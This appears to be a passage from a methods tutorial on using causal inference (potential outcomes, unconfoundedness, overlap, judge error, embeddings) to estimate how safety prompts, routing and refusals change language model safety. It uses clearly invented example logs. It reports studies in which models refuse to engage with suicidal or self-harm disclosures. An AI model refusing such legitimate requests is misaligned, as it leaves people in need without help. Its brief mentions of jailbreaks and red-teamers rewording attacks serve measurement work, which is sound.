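# Unconfoundedness and overlap when estimating how actions change language model safety

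## The question: would the response have been safer under another action?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as what a drug does to patients or what a training scheme does to wages. Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes they want to compare. Much of the field is about how to estimate the other outcome and when to trust the estimate. People who operate language models (programs that write text in reply to text) face the same problem when they try to find out what makes the replies safer. An operator may add a safety prompt, a set of standing instructions, to some requests, send others to a different model and refuse a few. The logs record only the result of the action taken on each request, not what would have happened under the alternatives.

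Comparing the logged results directly can be very misleading. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a router, which is software that picks a model for each query. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, their difficulty lowers that model's average and can make it look worse than the smaller one. For the same reason, a safety prompt can look worse than no prompt if an operator uses it only for risky requests.

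The unit of analysis is the task, which consists of one request and all the context the model receives, except what the operator's action adds. An action is anything the operator does with a task but could have done differently, such as adding a system prompt, switching on a guardrail (a filter on inputs or outputs), choosing a model, or refusing. Statisticians call the action the treatment. Covariates are everything the operator has recorded about the task before choosing the action.

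### Potential outcomes and the effects they define

X denotes the covariates, A the action, and Y the label on the response, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. In the simplest case, A = 1 means that the task got a safety prompt and A = 0 that it did not. Each task then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the label its response would have with the prompt, and Y(0) is the label it would have without it. If the task got the prompt, the log contains Y(1) but not Y(0), which is a counterfactual. Being unable to observe both outcomes is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference, the name Im and Cho (2023) use in *Active & Passive Causal Inference*, an introduction for machine learning researchers. The problem is less absolute for language models than for patients, since an operator can often store a task and replay it under the other action, but it still applies to ordinary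 logs.

No one can compute Y(1) − Y(0) for a single logged task, so analysts estimate averages. The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over all tasks. It is the change in the share of safe responses if every task got the prompt rather than none. The effect on the treated, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], averages only over the tasks that got the prompt. It is useful to an operator who is considering switching the prompt off and wants to know how much less safe the responses to those tasks would be. The two averages can differ greatly when the prompt helps some tasks more than others and the operator has targeted the tasks it helps more. A report on "the effect of the safety prompt" is incomplete unless it names the tasks it averages over.

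Often an operator has to choose which tasks should get an action. An assignment rule, π, makes this choice from the covariates, for instance "prompt if the topic is medical". The value of the rule is E[Y(π)], the share of safe responses if the rule chose the action for every task. The average effect is the value of the rule "always" minus the value of the rule "never". Frauen and colleagues use the same quantity, E[Y(π)], to choose prompts and other text from logged interactions.

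An analyst needs two assumptions to estimate any of these from a log. Unconfoundedness means that, among tasks with the same covariates, the action is independent of the potential outcomes. Overlap means that every kind of task, as described by the covariates, had a nonzero probability of receiving each action being compared.

### One well-defined action, and tasks that leave each other alone

Both assumptions presuppose that Y(1) is well defined. This requirement, usually called consistency, is that when a task receives action a, the label in the log is its potential outcome Y(a). It fails when one name covers several different actions. Suppose an operator rewrites the safety prompt in March but keeps logging both wordings as "safety prompt on". An estimate from that log is the effect of a mixture of the two wordings, in the proportions that happened to occur, and no later deployment will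 use that mixture. An action can be a bundle of changes (routing to another model usually changes the sampling settings too), provided the bundle is the same each time. Im and Cho use "consistency" for a related requirement, that the potential outcomes stay the same from one batch of data to the next. A silent update to the underlying model violates that requirement even if the prompt hasn't changed.

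Refusal is probably the hardest action to define precisely. When a filter returns a fixed message, the operator can log the refusal exactly. But when the analyst has to find refusals in the text of the responses, what counts as a refusal depends on the classifier. In *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in real chats, changing the classifier cut the number of refusals counted in one group of conversations from 978 to 339.

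The potential outcomes of a task must also not depend on what the operator does with other tasks. This assumption, which statisticians call no interference, is doubtful for chat services. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, point out that when a ChatGPT user asks for a response again, the new one may depend on the earlier ones even though the prompt is the same, and that an attacker will rewrite a request step by step until it works. A refusal on one of the attacker's tasks therefore shapes the next. An analysis that treats the two tasks as separate units would attribute the safe response to the refusal and the unsafe response that follows to whichever action the operator took next.

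The remedy for interference is to enlarge the unit to a whole conversation or a whole user, and to treat the series of actions within it as a single compound action. Im and Cho note that if outcomes depend on the entire history of actions, the number of actions to compare grows so fast that overlap becomes impossible to satisfy. Ten yes-or-no choices in a row make 1,024 possible histories. No interference seems a reasonable working assumption for single requests from separate users, but it becomes steadily less reasonable as conversations lengthen.

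### What counts as a safe response

A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same task under the same action can produce a safe response nine times and an unsafe one the tenth. Setting the sampling temperature to zero should make the model pick the most likely word every time, but some randomness can remain. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reran eleven models on the same inputs at temperature zero, and the outputs of three of them still varied by 3.1% to 5.7% from run to run. The potential outcome Y(a) is therefore one random draw. The safe-response probability, which stays the same from draw to draw, is the chance that a response to this task under action a meets the safety criterion. The averages above don't change, because the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over many tasks equals the mean difference between the two probabilities.

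When unsafe responses are rare, a handful of samples can show little about an action's effect. Davidov and colleagues consider a well-trained model that gives an unsafe response once in a million draws, and an analyst who can draw only ten responses per prompt. If the draws are independent, the first unsafe response arrives after a million attempts on average. Ten draws could not show whether an action had halved or doubled that rate. Estimating effects on rare failures requires either very many tasks or tasks on which failures are more common.

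The safety criterion should depend on what a response contains rather than on whether it is a refusal. Refusals are easy to detect, but counting every other response as unsafe would mislabel some safe answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI moved away from training models simply to refuse or comply because many requests have both legitimate and harmful uses, and a general answer without operational details can be safe. The researchers grade the output against a written content policy, asking for instance whether it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, and score helpfulness separately. In their tests, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, they drew four responses per prompt and graded each on its own.

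Yuan and colleagues average helpfulness only over the responses that graders marked safe, so as not to credit a model for helpful unsafe answers. That is sensible for describing one model, but it can mislead in a causal comparison of two actions, because the set of tasks with safe responses differs between them. If an action turns unsafe answers into cautious safe ones, those cautious answers enter its average and can make it look less helpful, even if no previously safe answer got worse.

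Refusing can also be the unsafe response. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They presented each post in four ways: alone, with labels classifying its content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped to write, and with both. Because every post went through all four conditions, the responses under each are observed rather than counterfactual, apart from randomness in sampling. Given the posts alone, one small model, Phi-4-mini, refused to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of them, depending on the data set. Adding the labels made the models engage more but did not reliably make their responses less risky. The protocol reduced both refusals and risk. An analyst who had coded every refusal as safe would have concluded from the same responses that the protocol did harm.

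### When the judge's errors depend on the action

Human raters can't read every response in a large log, so the label Y usually comes from another language model, the judge, and judges make mistakes. Call the judge's sensitivity the chance that it passes a response that really is safe, and its specificity the chance that it fails one that really is unsafe. If p is the true share of safe responses under some action, the share that the judge passes is

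sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows how a judge's errors affect a comparison between two actions. If the judge is equally accurate under both, the difference in pass rates equals the true difference times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 therefore shrinks every effect to 85% of its size, which is tolerable because the sign never changes.

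When the accuracy differs between the actions, a second term appears. With p₁ for the true share of safe responses under action 1, it is

(change in sensitivity) × p₁ − (change in specificity) × (1 − p₁),

where "change" means the judge's value under action 1 minus its value under action 0. In Schultzberg's numerical illustration a change to a product truly raises the share of good outputs by 2.0 points, to 65%. The judge is three points less sensitive on the new outputs. The shrunken effect is +1.7 points, the extra term is −1.95, and the judge reports a loss of 0.25 points. Collecting more tasks only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

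Randomizing the action does not protect against the judge's errors either. It makes the tasks under the two actions comparable, but the judge makes its errors afterwards, when it scores the responses. Schultzberg notes that the same analysis applies when a judge scores live traffic in a randomized A/B test. According to Frauen and colleagues, if the judge is biased and there are no unbiased human labels to compare it with, the data cannot establish the true effect, however many responses the judge scores.

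Safety prompts look especially likely to cause this, because they change the tone of responses as well as the substance. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of existing responses, changed nothing else, and asked eleven judges which version was safer, so the right answer was always a tie. Most of the judges favored the apologetic version, in the worst case by a margin of up to 98%, though one (Command R) clearly favored the original. When the judges compared responses from two different models, which is closer to real use, the apology mattered less but still moved the result by more than two points for nine of the eleven. The judges date from 2024 or before and were choosing between pairs rather than grading single responses, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current practice, but the mechanism probably does. Goel and colleagues hid the prompt condition from their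 judges, which is good practice, but an apology in a response still gives the judge a hint about the condition.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured such a distortion directly, using unsupported claims rather than safety as the outcome. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under several follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer had an overall F1 score (a common summary of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt conditions. With 48 responses per condition, some of that spread could be chance. On 300 matched pairs of model and question, the scorer's labels showed that a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. A more careful rater's labels for the same responses showed a rise of 2.3 points, with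 an interval that included zero. That estimate is better but not definitive, because both of Crayton's reference raters were themselves language models.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct a raw pass rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and how to compute a confidence interval for the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparisons are more fragile than single scores because the judge's calibration may not hold equally well for both models. The analyst therefore needs a fair number of human labels on responses from each action. When Crayton tried a separate correction for each prompt with 48 labelled responses apiece, one contrast came out at +3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to be useful. Relabelling the same tasks under both actions and comparing the labels directly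 worked much better.

### An invented log of 10,000 tasks

In an invented data set, an operator handles 10,000 tasks, 6,000 low-risk and 4,000 high-risk. The safety prompt helps with both kinds, but it helps much more with the high-risk tasks, so the operator has targeted it at those.

| Invented data | Low-risk | High-risk | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Safe-response probability without the prompt | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.816 |
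| Safe-response probability with the prompt | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.908 |
| Share of tasks with the prompt | 10% | 80% | 38% |
| Tasks with the prompt | 600 | 3,200 | 3,800 |
| Safe responses among them | 588 | 2,560 | 3,148 |
| Tasks without the prompt | 5,400 | 800 | 6,200 |
| Safe responses among them | 5,184 | 480 | 5,664 |

Because the data are invented, we know the true effects. If every task got the prompt, 90.8% of responses would be safe, and if none did, 81.6% would be, so the average effect is +9.2 points. Under the operator's current habit, 88.1% are safe. Giving the prompt to all high-risk tasks and no others would raise this to 89.6%, achieving most of the available gain. An operator who suspects that the prompt makes harmless answers stiffer and less useful might prefer this rule to using the prompt on every task.

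If the operator ran a perfectly randomized experiment on these invented tasks but used a judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.90 to label the responses, the experiment would show +7.8 points instead of +9.2, provided the judge was equally accurate under both actions. If the judge's sensitivity fell by ten points on responses written under the safety prompt, perhaps because their stock warnings led it to label them unsafe, the experiment would show −1.3. If specificity fell by ten points there instead, that would add only 0.9 points to the +7.8. Sensitivity matters more here because it applies to safe responses, which make up nine in ten.

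We again assume that every label in the log is correct. The analyst has only the log. Among the 3,800 tasks with the prompt, 3,148 responses were safe, or 82.8%. Among the 6,200 without it, 5,664 were safe, or 91.4%. The raw difference is −8.5 points (from the unrounded rates). An operator who acted on it would remove the prompt, even though the prompt makes responses safer.

The raw difference is the sum of two quantities, and the identity holds for any log that satisfies consistency:

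E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]).

The first term on the right is the effect on the treated, which here are the 3,800 tasks that got the prompt. Without the prompt, 576 of the low-risk tasks and 1,920 of the high-risk tasks would have had safe responses, a total of 2,496, or 65.7%. With it, 82.8% did. The prompt therefore raised the share of safe responses among these tasks by 17.2 points, nearly double the average effect, because 3,200 of them are high-risk, and the prompt increases safety most on high-risk tasks.

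The term in brackets is the selection difference, which is the gap in safety between the two groups of tasks if neither had received the prompt. The tasks that got the prompt would have been 65.7% safe without it, against 91.4% for the tasks that did not get it, a gap of −25.7 points. This gap measures only how much riskier the operator's chosen tasks were to begin with. Adding it to +17.2 gives −8.5. The more accurately an operator picks out the dangerous tasks, the more harmful the safety measure looks in the log.

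Within each risk level, responses were safer with the prompt. Low-risk responses were safe 98% of the time with the prompt and 96% without it, and high-risk responses 80% and 60%. Yet the prompt looks worse overall, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. Im and Cho illustrate it with graduate admissions, where women applied more often to the department that rejected most applicants. In the invented log, risk level is the only thing that affects both the operator's choice and the safety of the response, so unconfoundedness holds once the analyst includes it as a covariate. Overlap holds too, since the probability of getting the prompt is 10% for low-risk tasks and 80% for high-risk tasks, and the log has hundreds of tasks for every combination of risk level and action. Averaging the within-level differences over all 10,000 tasks, 2 points for the 6,000 low-risk tasks and 20 points for the 4,000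 high-risk tasks, gives the true effect of 9.2 points. Weighting or regression would give the same figure.

All of this depends on the log having a column for risk. Without that column, the same 10,000 rows would be equally consistent with a prompt that makes every kind of task less safe.

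## What must be recorded for unconfoundedness to hold

In the invented log, a column for risk was enough to recover the true effect. In a real log, the recorded covariates may not be enough. It depends on how a person or software chose the action for each task, so the analyst has to find that out first.

For an action a, unconfoundedness is the condition

Y(a) ⊥ A | X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among tasks with the same covariates, knowing which action a task got is no help in predicting whether its response would be safe under a. The condition is about potential outcomes, not about the label in the log. If the safety prompt works, tasks that got it will have safer responses, so the logged label Y depends on A even in a perfect experiment. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, point out that if the logged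 label were independent of the action as well, the action would have no effect.

### From potential outcomes to observed rates

Under unconfoundedness, overlap and consistency, an analyst can express E[Y(a)], which involves unobserved responses, as an average of observable rates. The proof takes three steps, and Feder and colleagues give it in much the same form. P(X = x) is the share of all tasks with covariates x.

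E[Y(a)] = Σₓ P(X = x) × E[Y(a) | X = x]

This is only arithmetic. The mean over all tasks equals the means within the covariate groups, weighted by the size of each group.

= Σₓ P(X = x) × E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a]

Unconfoundedness means that, within a group of tasks, those that got action a are as safe under a, on average, as the whole group would be. The analyst can therefore estimate the group's average safety under a from those tasks alone. This also requires overlap, because if no task in the group could get action a, the analyst would have no outcomes to average.

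= Σₓ P(X = x) × E[Y | X = x, A = a]

This step uses consistency. For tasks that got action a, the label in the log is Y(a).

In the invented log, the last line gives 0.6 × 588/600 + 0.4 × 2,560/3,200 = 0.908 with the prompt and 0.6 × 5,184/5,400 + 0.4 × 480/800 = 0.816 without it, which are the true values. The raw comparison uses the same four rates but weights them wrongly, because low-risk tasks make up 60% of the whole log but only 16% of the tasks with the prompt and 87% of those without it.

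Some papers assume more than the proof needs. *How to Select Predictive Models for Causal Inference?* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2023) and *RAW* both require {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ A | X, meaning that the pair of potential outcomes is independent of the action given the covariates. This implies that each potential outcome is independent of the action, but the converse doesn't hold. Suppose that, in one covariate group, half the prompted tasks would be safe under either action and half unsafe under either, while half the unprompted tasks would be safe only with the prompt and half only without it. Y(0) and Y(1) each equal 1 half the time in both sets of tasks, so each is independent of the action. The pair isn't, because the prompt would change every label among the unprompted tasks and none among the prompted ones. The estimated average effect is still correct, at zero, because the proof handles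 one action at a time.

It's hard to think of a realistic way of choosing actions that would break only the joint version, so an analyst who wants averages can ignore the difference. To estimate the effect on the treated, the analyst needs the assumption only for Y(0), because the log already contains Y(1) for the tasks that got the prompt.

### The same data with a column missing

Suppose half of the high-risk tasks in the invented data use an adversarial framing, such as a role-play meant to get around the model's safety training. The operator's staff add the prompt more often when they notice this framing, but the log has no column for the framing.

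| Invented data, high-risk tasks | No framing | Adversarial framing | All high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Safe-response probability without the prompt | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Safe-response probability with the prompt | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Share of tasks with the prompt | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| Tasks with the prompt | 1,300 | 1,900 | 3,200 |
| Safe responses among them | 1,170 | 1,330 | 2,500 |
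| Tasks without the prompt | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Safe responses among them | 560 | 40 | 600 |

The averages for high-risk tasks are the same as before, so the true effects are still +20 points among high-risk tasks and +9.2 overall. But the analyst sees only the last column of counts, where 78.1% of high-risk responses were safe with the prompt and 75.0% without it. Adjusting for risk level alone gives +3.1 points among high-risk tasks. Combining this with the +2 points for low-risk tasks gives about +2.5 overall, roughly a quarter of the true effect.

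The proof fails at the step that uses unconfoundedness. Without the prompt, 60% of all high-risk tasks would have safe responses, but the analyst has to estimate that figure from the 800 tasks that didn't get the prompt, and 700 of those had no adversarial framing. The safe-response rate among the 800 is 75%, which is 15 points too high. The estimated rate with the prompt is only 1.9 points too low, because the 3,200 prompted tasks include most of the high-risk tasks. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from the 800 tasks that the operator's staff left unprompted because they looked harmless.

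The analyst couldn't detect this problem from the log, because a prompt that really did add only 3.1 points, on high-risk tasks without any hidden framing, could produce the same counts. Sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion, but the analyst can't rule one out from the log alone. If the log had a column for framing, the analyst could adjust for it and would find an effect of +10 points without the framing and +30 with it, which averages to +20.

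### Recording the choice or recording the task

A confounder has to affect both the action and the safety of the response. The analyst can therefore satisfy unconfoundedness by recording either everything that influenced the choice of action or everything that influences how safe the response would be.

Recording everything that affects the outcome is impossible in practice for patients, but more plausible for language models. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) note in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a stateless model, which keeps no memory between requests, responds only to its input and internal randomness, not to who is asking. Suppose the log holds the model version, the sampling settings and the whole input, including earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool outputs, and the judge sees only the task and the response. Then two tasks with identical records have the same probability of a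 safe response under each action, regardless of what the users wanted or why the operator chose the action.

The proof averages within groups of tasks, but hardly any two tasks have identical records, so the analyst has to form groups by reducing the text to a few features. Any information lost this way can become a hidden confounder again. In the invented data, the text of the tasks contained the adversarial framing, but the analyst lost it by reducing each task to a risk level.

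Recording what influenced the choice is often easier, since many choices depend on much less than the full text. If a single score determines a router's choice, recording that score is enough, even if it measures risk poorly, because it contains everything that influenced the choice. The difficulty is finding out what the choice actually depended on.

### What to log when software chooses

If an operator adds the safety prompt to tasks that a classifier scores above some threshold between 0 and 1, the operator should log the exact score, the threshold in force and the classifier version. A label of "high" or "low" isn't enough if the threshold has moved or if staff looked at the scores and made exceptions. Among tasks labelled "high", one that scored 0.95 is then more likely to have received the prompt than one that scored 0.55, and it's probably more dangerous too. Rescoring the old tasks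 with a newer classifier doesn't fix this, because the new scores didn't determine which tasks received the prompt.

A rule-based router might use the request's language and length, the customer's price plan and the current server load. The operator should log the value of every input to the rule at the moment of the decision. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust routing logs, but for a router that follows written rules, an operator can answer it by reading the rules. Fallbacks are easy to overlook. If the router turns to a second model when the first one times out or refuses, the log has to include the failed attempt, because tasks that have already failed once aren't typical.

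A rule that chooses actions using only the logged inputs X and a random number U that is independent of the task satisfies unconfoundedness. The action is then A = r(X, U), so among tasks with the same X, only U can make the action differ, and U is unrelated to how safe the response would be under any given action.

Many rules have no U, though. Suppose the invented operator had given the prompt to all 4,000 high-risk tasks and to none of the 6,000 low-risk ones. Unconfoundedness would hold, because the action would never vary within a risk level and a constant is independent of everything. But the log would contain no evidence about what the prompt did for either kind of task. It would show only that 80% of high-risk responses were safe with the prompt and 96% of low-risk responses were safe without it. Dropping the risk column to allow a comparison would restore overlap but also bring back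 the confounding, and the prompt would appear to lower the share of safe responses by 16 percentage points.

### What to log when people choose

People act on information that isn't logged. An operator who switches on a safety prompt after an incident may be reacting to a complaint, or to a newly published jailbreak (a wording that gets around a model's safety training). That week's tasks may be unusually dangerous because other attackers are trying the same jailbreak, which makes the prompt look worse than it is. The bias can also go the other way. Some weeks are bad by chance, and the following week would have been better without any change, so the prompt appears to have caused the improvement.

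Operators should therefore log when each change took effect, which tasks it covered and why they made it. *RAW* recommends calendar time as a standard covariate wherever logs have timestamps. But adjusting for time can't help if the operator turned the prompt on for everybody at once, because no period then has tasks both with and without the prompt. The analyst can only compare tasks from before and after the switch, and has to argue that the tasks themselves didn't change.

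Red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its faults, are harder still because they learn from each attempt. When an attack fails, they reword it, or they try it on another model or with a guardrail off. If a tester turns to model B only after model A has refused four times, B receives a harder goal and an attack that has been improved four times. The log needs the attempt number, all earlier attempts and their results, the tester's identity and the instructions the tester was following. *RAW* found that ordinary users also retry after a refusal. Earlier results are legitimate covariates for the current attempt because they come before its action, but they are also effects of earlier actions, which makes a whole series difficult to analyze. Comparing only first attempts is a simple way to avoid this problem, but it provides no information about persistent attackers.

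When users choose the model themselves and a judge labels the responses from the text alone, the users' private reasons for their choice matter only to the extent that the analyst's covariates miss something in the text. If the users' own ratings are the outcome, those reasons can also affect the ratings directly. Jin and Syrgkanis describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates that model more highly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get responses full of jargon and tend to like them. Their expertise affects both the responses they see and the ratings they give, but most logs don't record it.

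Letting users choose their model probably biases safety ratings more than quality ratings. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will look for the least restrictive model and won't report it for supplying them. Adding the response itself to the covariates doesn't help. Jin and Syrgkanis show that if users' hidden traits influenced which model they chose, those traits can still bias the comparison among tasks with the same context and output. Their solution combines the log with a small randomized experiment and replays of stored tasks. An operator without an experiment could record users' goals and expertise, but it's more realistic to have someone other than the user label the responses.

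### When the model's own sampler chooses

Some actions, particularly refusals, often come from the model rather than the operator. Given exactly the same input and settings, the sampler, which draws the words, may by chance produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, call each such interaction a micro experiment, with a single unit that could have received a different response.

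One method requires the log to include at least one response that the user could have received but didn't, and how probable that response was relative to the one the user saw. An analyst can then estimate the effect of a feature, such as a friendly tone, without recording the user's characteristics or modelling how they relate to the response. Some providers return word probabilities with the response. Where they don't, the analyst can send the stored input to the same model several more times and estimate how often the feature would have appeared. This roughly doubles the cost for each task in the simplest case, but an operator can do it offline and for a sample of tasks.

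The estimate is the effect of the feature as the model produces it, including whatever usually accompanies it. If refusals are usually short and apologetic, the estimate is for short, apologetic refusals. The outcome has to come after the response, for instance whether the user gets an unsafe answer on the next turn. A refusal is part of the response, so it makes little sense to ask how it affected the safety of that same response.

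For a simpler analysis without the extra responses, the log must contain everything that could shift the model's probabilities, which means the full input, the exact model version, the temperature and the other sampling settings. Leaving out the temperature matters if users can change it, because those who do may well be the ones testing the model's limits.

The sampler's draw is random only among identical inputs, and models adapt to the people they talk to. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) gives an example from a trial of a chatbot for personal reflection. Participants who had doubts about their careers at the start drew more praise from the chatbot. Those who got more praise also reported more doubt, which might suggest that the praise was doing harm, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the initial doubts. They could do this because they had measured doubt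 before the conversations.

### Which variables to leave out

Adjusting for some columns creates bias, most obviously when the action affects them. Suppose that on high-risk tasks the invented prompt works only by making the model answer briefly. Seventy percent of responses are short with the prompt and 20% without it. Short responses are safe 92% of the time and long ones 52%, with or without the prompt. The overall safety rates are therefore 80% with the prompt and 60% without it, as before. An analyst who adjusts for response length finds no difference among short responses or among long ones, and wrongly concludes that the prompt does nothing, because the adjustment removes the effect the prompt has through length.

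Later turns in the conversation have the same problem, since the user writes them after reading the response. Frauen and colleagues list retrieved documents as part of the context in one place and treat them as an intermediate step between the system's actions and the answer in another. Both can be right, depending on the order of events. If the system fetches the documents before anyone chooses the action, they are covariates. If the action changes what the system fetches, they are a result of the action, and the analyst should leave them out of the adjustment when estimating its total effect. Recording a timestamp for every field is enough to tell which applies in most cases.

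A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and adjusting for it can create or distort a link between them. Restricting the data to certain values of a collider has the same effect, so the bias often arises before the analysis starts. Suppose the operator flips a coin to decide which of the 4,000 invented high-risk tasks get the prompt. Reviewers then read all the unsafe responses. Because the prompt is new, they also read half of the safe responses written with it, but only a tenth of the safe ones written without it. Among the responses they read, 800 of 1,200 are safe with the prompt (66.7%) and 120 of 920 without it (13.0%). An analyst who used only the reviewed responses would report an effect of almost 54 points, when the true effect is 20, even though the prompt was assigned at random.

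A collider can come before the action. Suppose an operator flags an account either because it belongs to a pilot program, whose members usually get the prompt, or because its owner has sent dangerous requests. Among flagged accounts, those outside the pilot must have a dangerous history, so the tasks without the prompt come from riskier users. The prompt then looks better than it is, even if pilot membership and dangerous requests are unrelated among users in general. This bias requires a rather particular arrangement of causes, so when it's unclear whether a variable from before the action is a confounder or a collider, leaving it out is probably the bigger risk.

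Variables that predict only the action should also be left out of the covariates. Suppose two servers handle the tasks, and the server affects how often a task gets the prompt but not how the model responds. Adjusting for the server removes no confounding, and it makes the estimate noisier by splitting the data into groups with more lopsided propensities. If a confounder is still missing, adjusting can also make the bias worse, because it discards variation in the action that is unrelated to the confounder, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of what remains. In the invented data with hidden framing, suppose one server adds the prompt to 35% of the unframed high-risk tasks and 90% of the framed ones, the other adds it to 95% and 100%, and the tasks are split evenly between them. The overall shares are still 65% and 95%. Adjusting for the server as well as for risk moves the estimate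 for high-risk tasks from +3.1 points to +0.3, further from the true +20. With other numbers the bias can shrink instead, but there is no good reason to risk it.

Such a variable is still worth logging because it may be usable as an instrument, something that shifts the action without directly affecting the outcome. Athey and colleagues describe how a randomly assigned algorithm can serve as an instrument, and they compare a change of system prompt to this. Variables that affect only safety are worth including as covariates because they usually make the estimate more precise, though they don't remove bias.

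### What a prompt embedding may lose

Because much of the confounding is in the text, analysts often use an embedding of the text as a covariate. An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Feder and colleagues warn that any such summary must capture every aspect of the text that confounds the comparison, and that no test on the data can confirm that it does.

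Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, state the requirement exactly. Write W for the full text, recorded before the action and sufficient for adjustment, and Z for its embedding. Then Z can replace W if, for each action a,

E[ E[Y | A = a, Z] ] = E[ E[Y | A = a, W] ].

Averaging the observed safe rates over groups with the same embedding must give the same answer as averaging them over groups with the same text. The embedding can leave out any detail that doesn't change this average. Schulte and colleagues assume that this condition holds for the embeddings they study, and ask how to estimate well when it does. They show that the individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning, because a rotated version would hold the same information. There is therefore little reason to expect that only a few of them matter, which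 makes it hard to justify methods that rely on this, such as the lasso (a regression that sets most coefficients to zero).

Whether unconfoundedness is likely to hold when we adjust for a text embedding depends on what information the embedding keeps. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) analyzes a simple model of text in which each document is a mixture of topics and the writer draws each word at random from that mixture. In this model, adjusting for the embedding is equivalent to adjusting for the topic mixture, so the embedding is a good enough covariate if and only if the topics capture all of the confounding.

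That condition is worrying for safety work because a plain question about a dangerous chemical and the same question inside a role-play have mostly the same topics. Freyaldenhoven's model also doesn't account for word order, which can determine whether a request is for a warning or for the dangerous information itself. A short framing in a long prompt is also easy to miss, since ten words out of a thousand make up only 1% of an embedding that averages over the words. In theory, the topic mixture can be fully recovered from an ideal embedding, but a regression on a few thousand tasks may not detect a difference that small. Modern embedding models account for word order and may well keep more information, but the proofs don't cover them, so the condition remains an assumption for those models.

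Partial information about a confounder can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose an embedding of the invented high-risk tasks lets the analyst flag 80% of those with an adversarial framing and 10% of those without, and suppose the flag depends on nothing else. Adjusting for it raises the estimate from +3.1 points to +9.3, still less than half of the true +20. Among the unflagged tasks, those with an adversarial framing still nearly always get the prompt and are still much more dangerous than the rest.

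*RAW* combines an embedding with a moderation score, which is a separate classifier's rating of how risky a prompt is. It lists style and markers of jailbreak attempts among the things that both might still miss. When the operator already suspects a particular confounder, recording it in a separate column is safer, even if a language model has to read the tasks and fill it in. Feder and colleagues describe another approach, training the embedding to predict both the action and the outcome so that it's more likely to keep the information that matters for the comparison.

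Sometimes the logged text doesn't contain the confounder. A classifier may have read the user's account history while the log kept only the message, in which case no embedding of the message can make up for the missing history. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) covers the case where analysts have the full covariates for past data but only text for new cases. Its method first estimates outcomes under each action from the full covariates, then trains a second model to predict the resulting effect from the text. An operator who can recover the account histories for the old tasks could do the same.

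An embedding can also contain too much. If an analyst embeds everything the model received, including the safety prompt, the embedding reveals which tasks got the prompt, and no two tasks with similar embeddings will differ in their action. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, study a version of this problem in which the action is a property of the text, such as positive wording in a review. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the action from the embedding. They prove that the share of texts with propensities between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. If a classifier can predict the action with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of the texts have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

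Confounders predict the action by definition, so erasing everything in the embedding that predicts the action would remove them too. Neubrander and colleagues instead mask the words that define the action before they train the embedding, which improved overlap and reduced bias in their simulations. For a safety prompt, the analyst can do the same by embedding the task without the operator's addition. Subtler traces of the action are harder to handle. If one product wraps every request in its own template and always adds the safety prompt, the template also reveals the action. The analyst can mask the template if it has no influence on how the model responds. If it does, the template is a confounder, and no choice of embedding can make up for the lack of responses to that template without the safety prompt.

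## Whether every kind of task could have received every action

If a product adds the safety prompt to every request, its log has nothing to compare the prompt with, however carefully the operator has recorded the covariates. Overlap is the assumption that rules this out. The propensity, e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x), is the probability that a task with covariates x gets the prompt. Overlap requires that

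0 < e(X) < 1

for every kind of task that occurs. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, distinguish this from strict overlap, which requires some fixed margin η above zero such that

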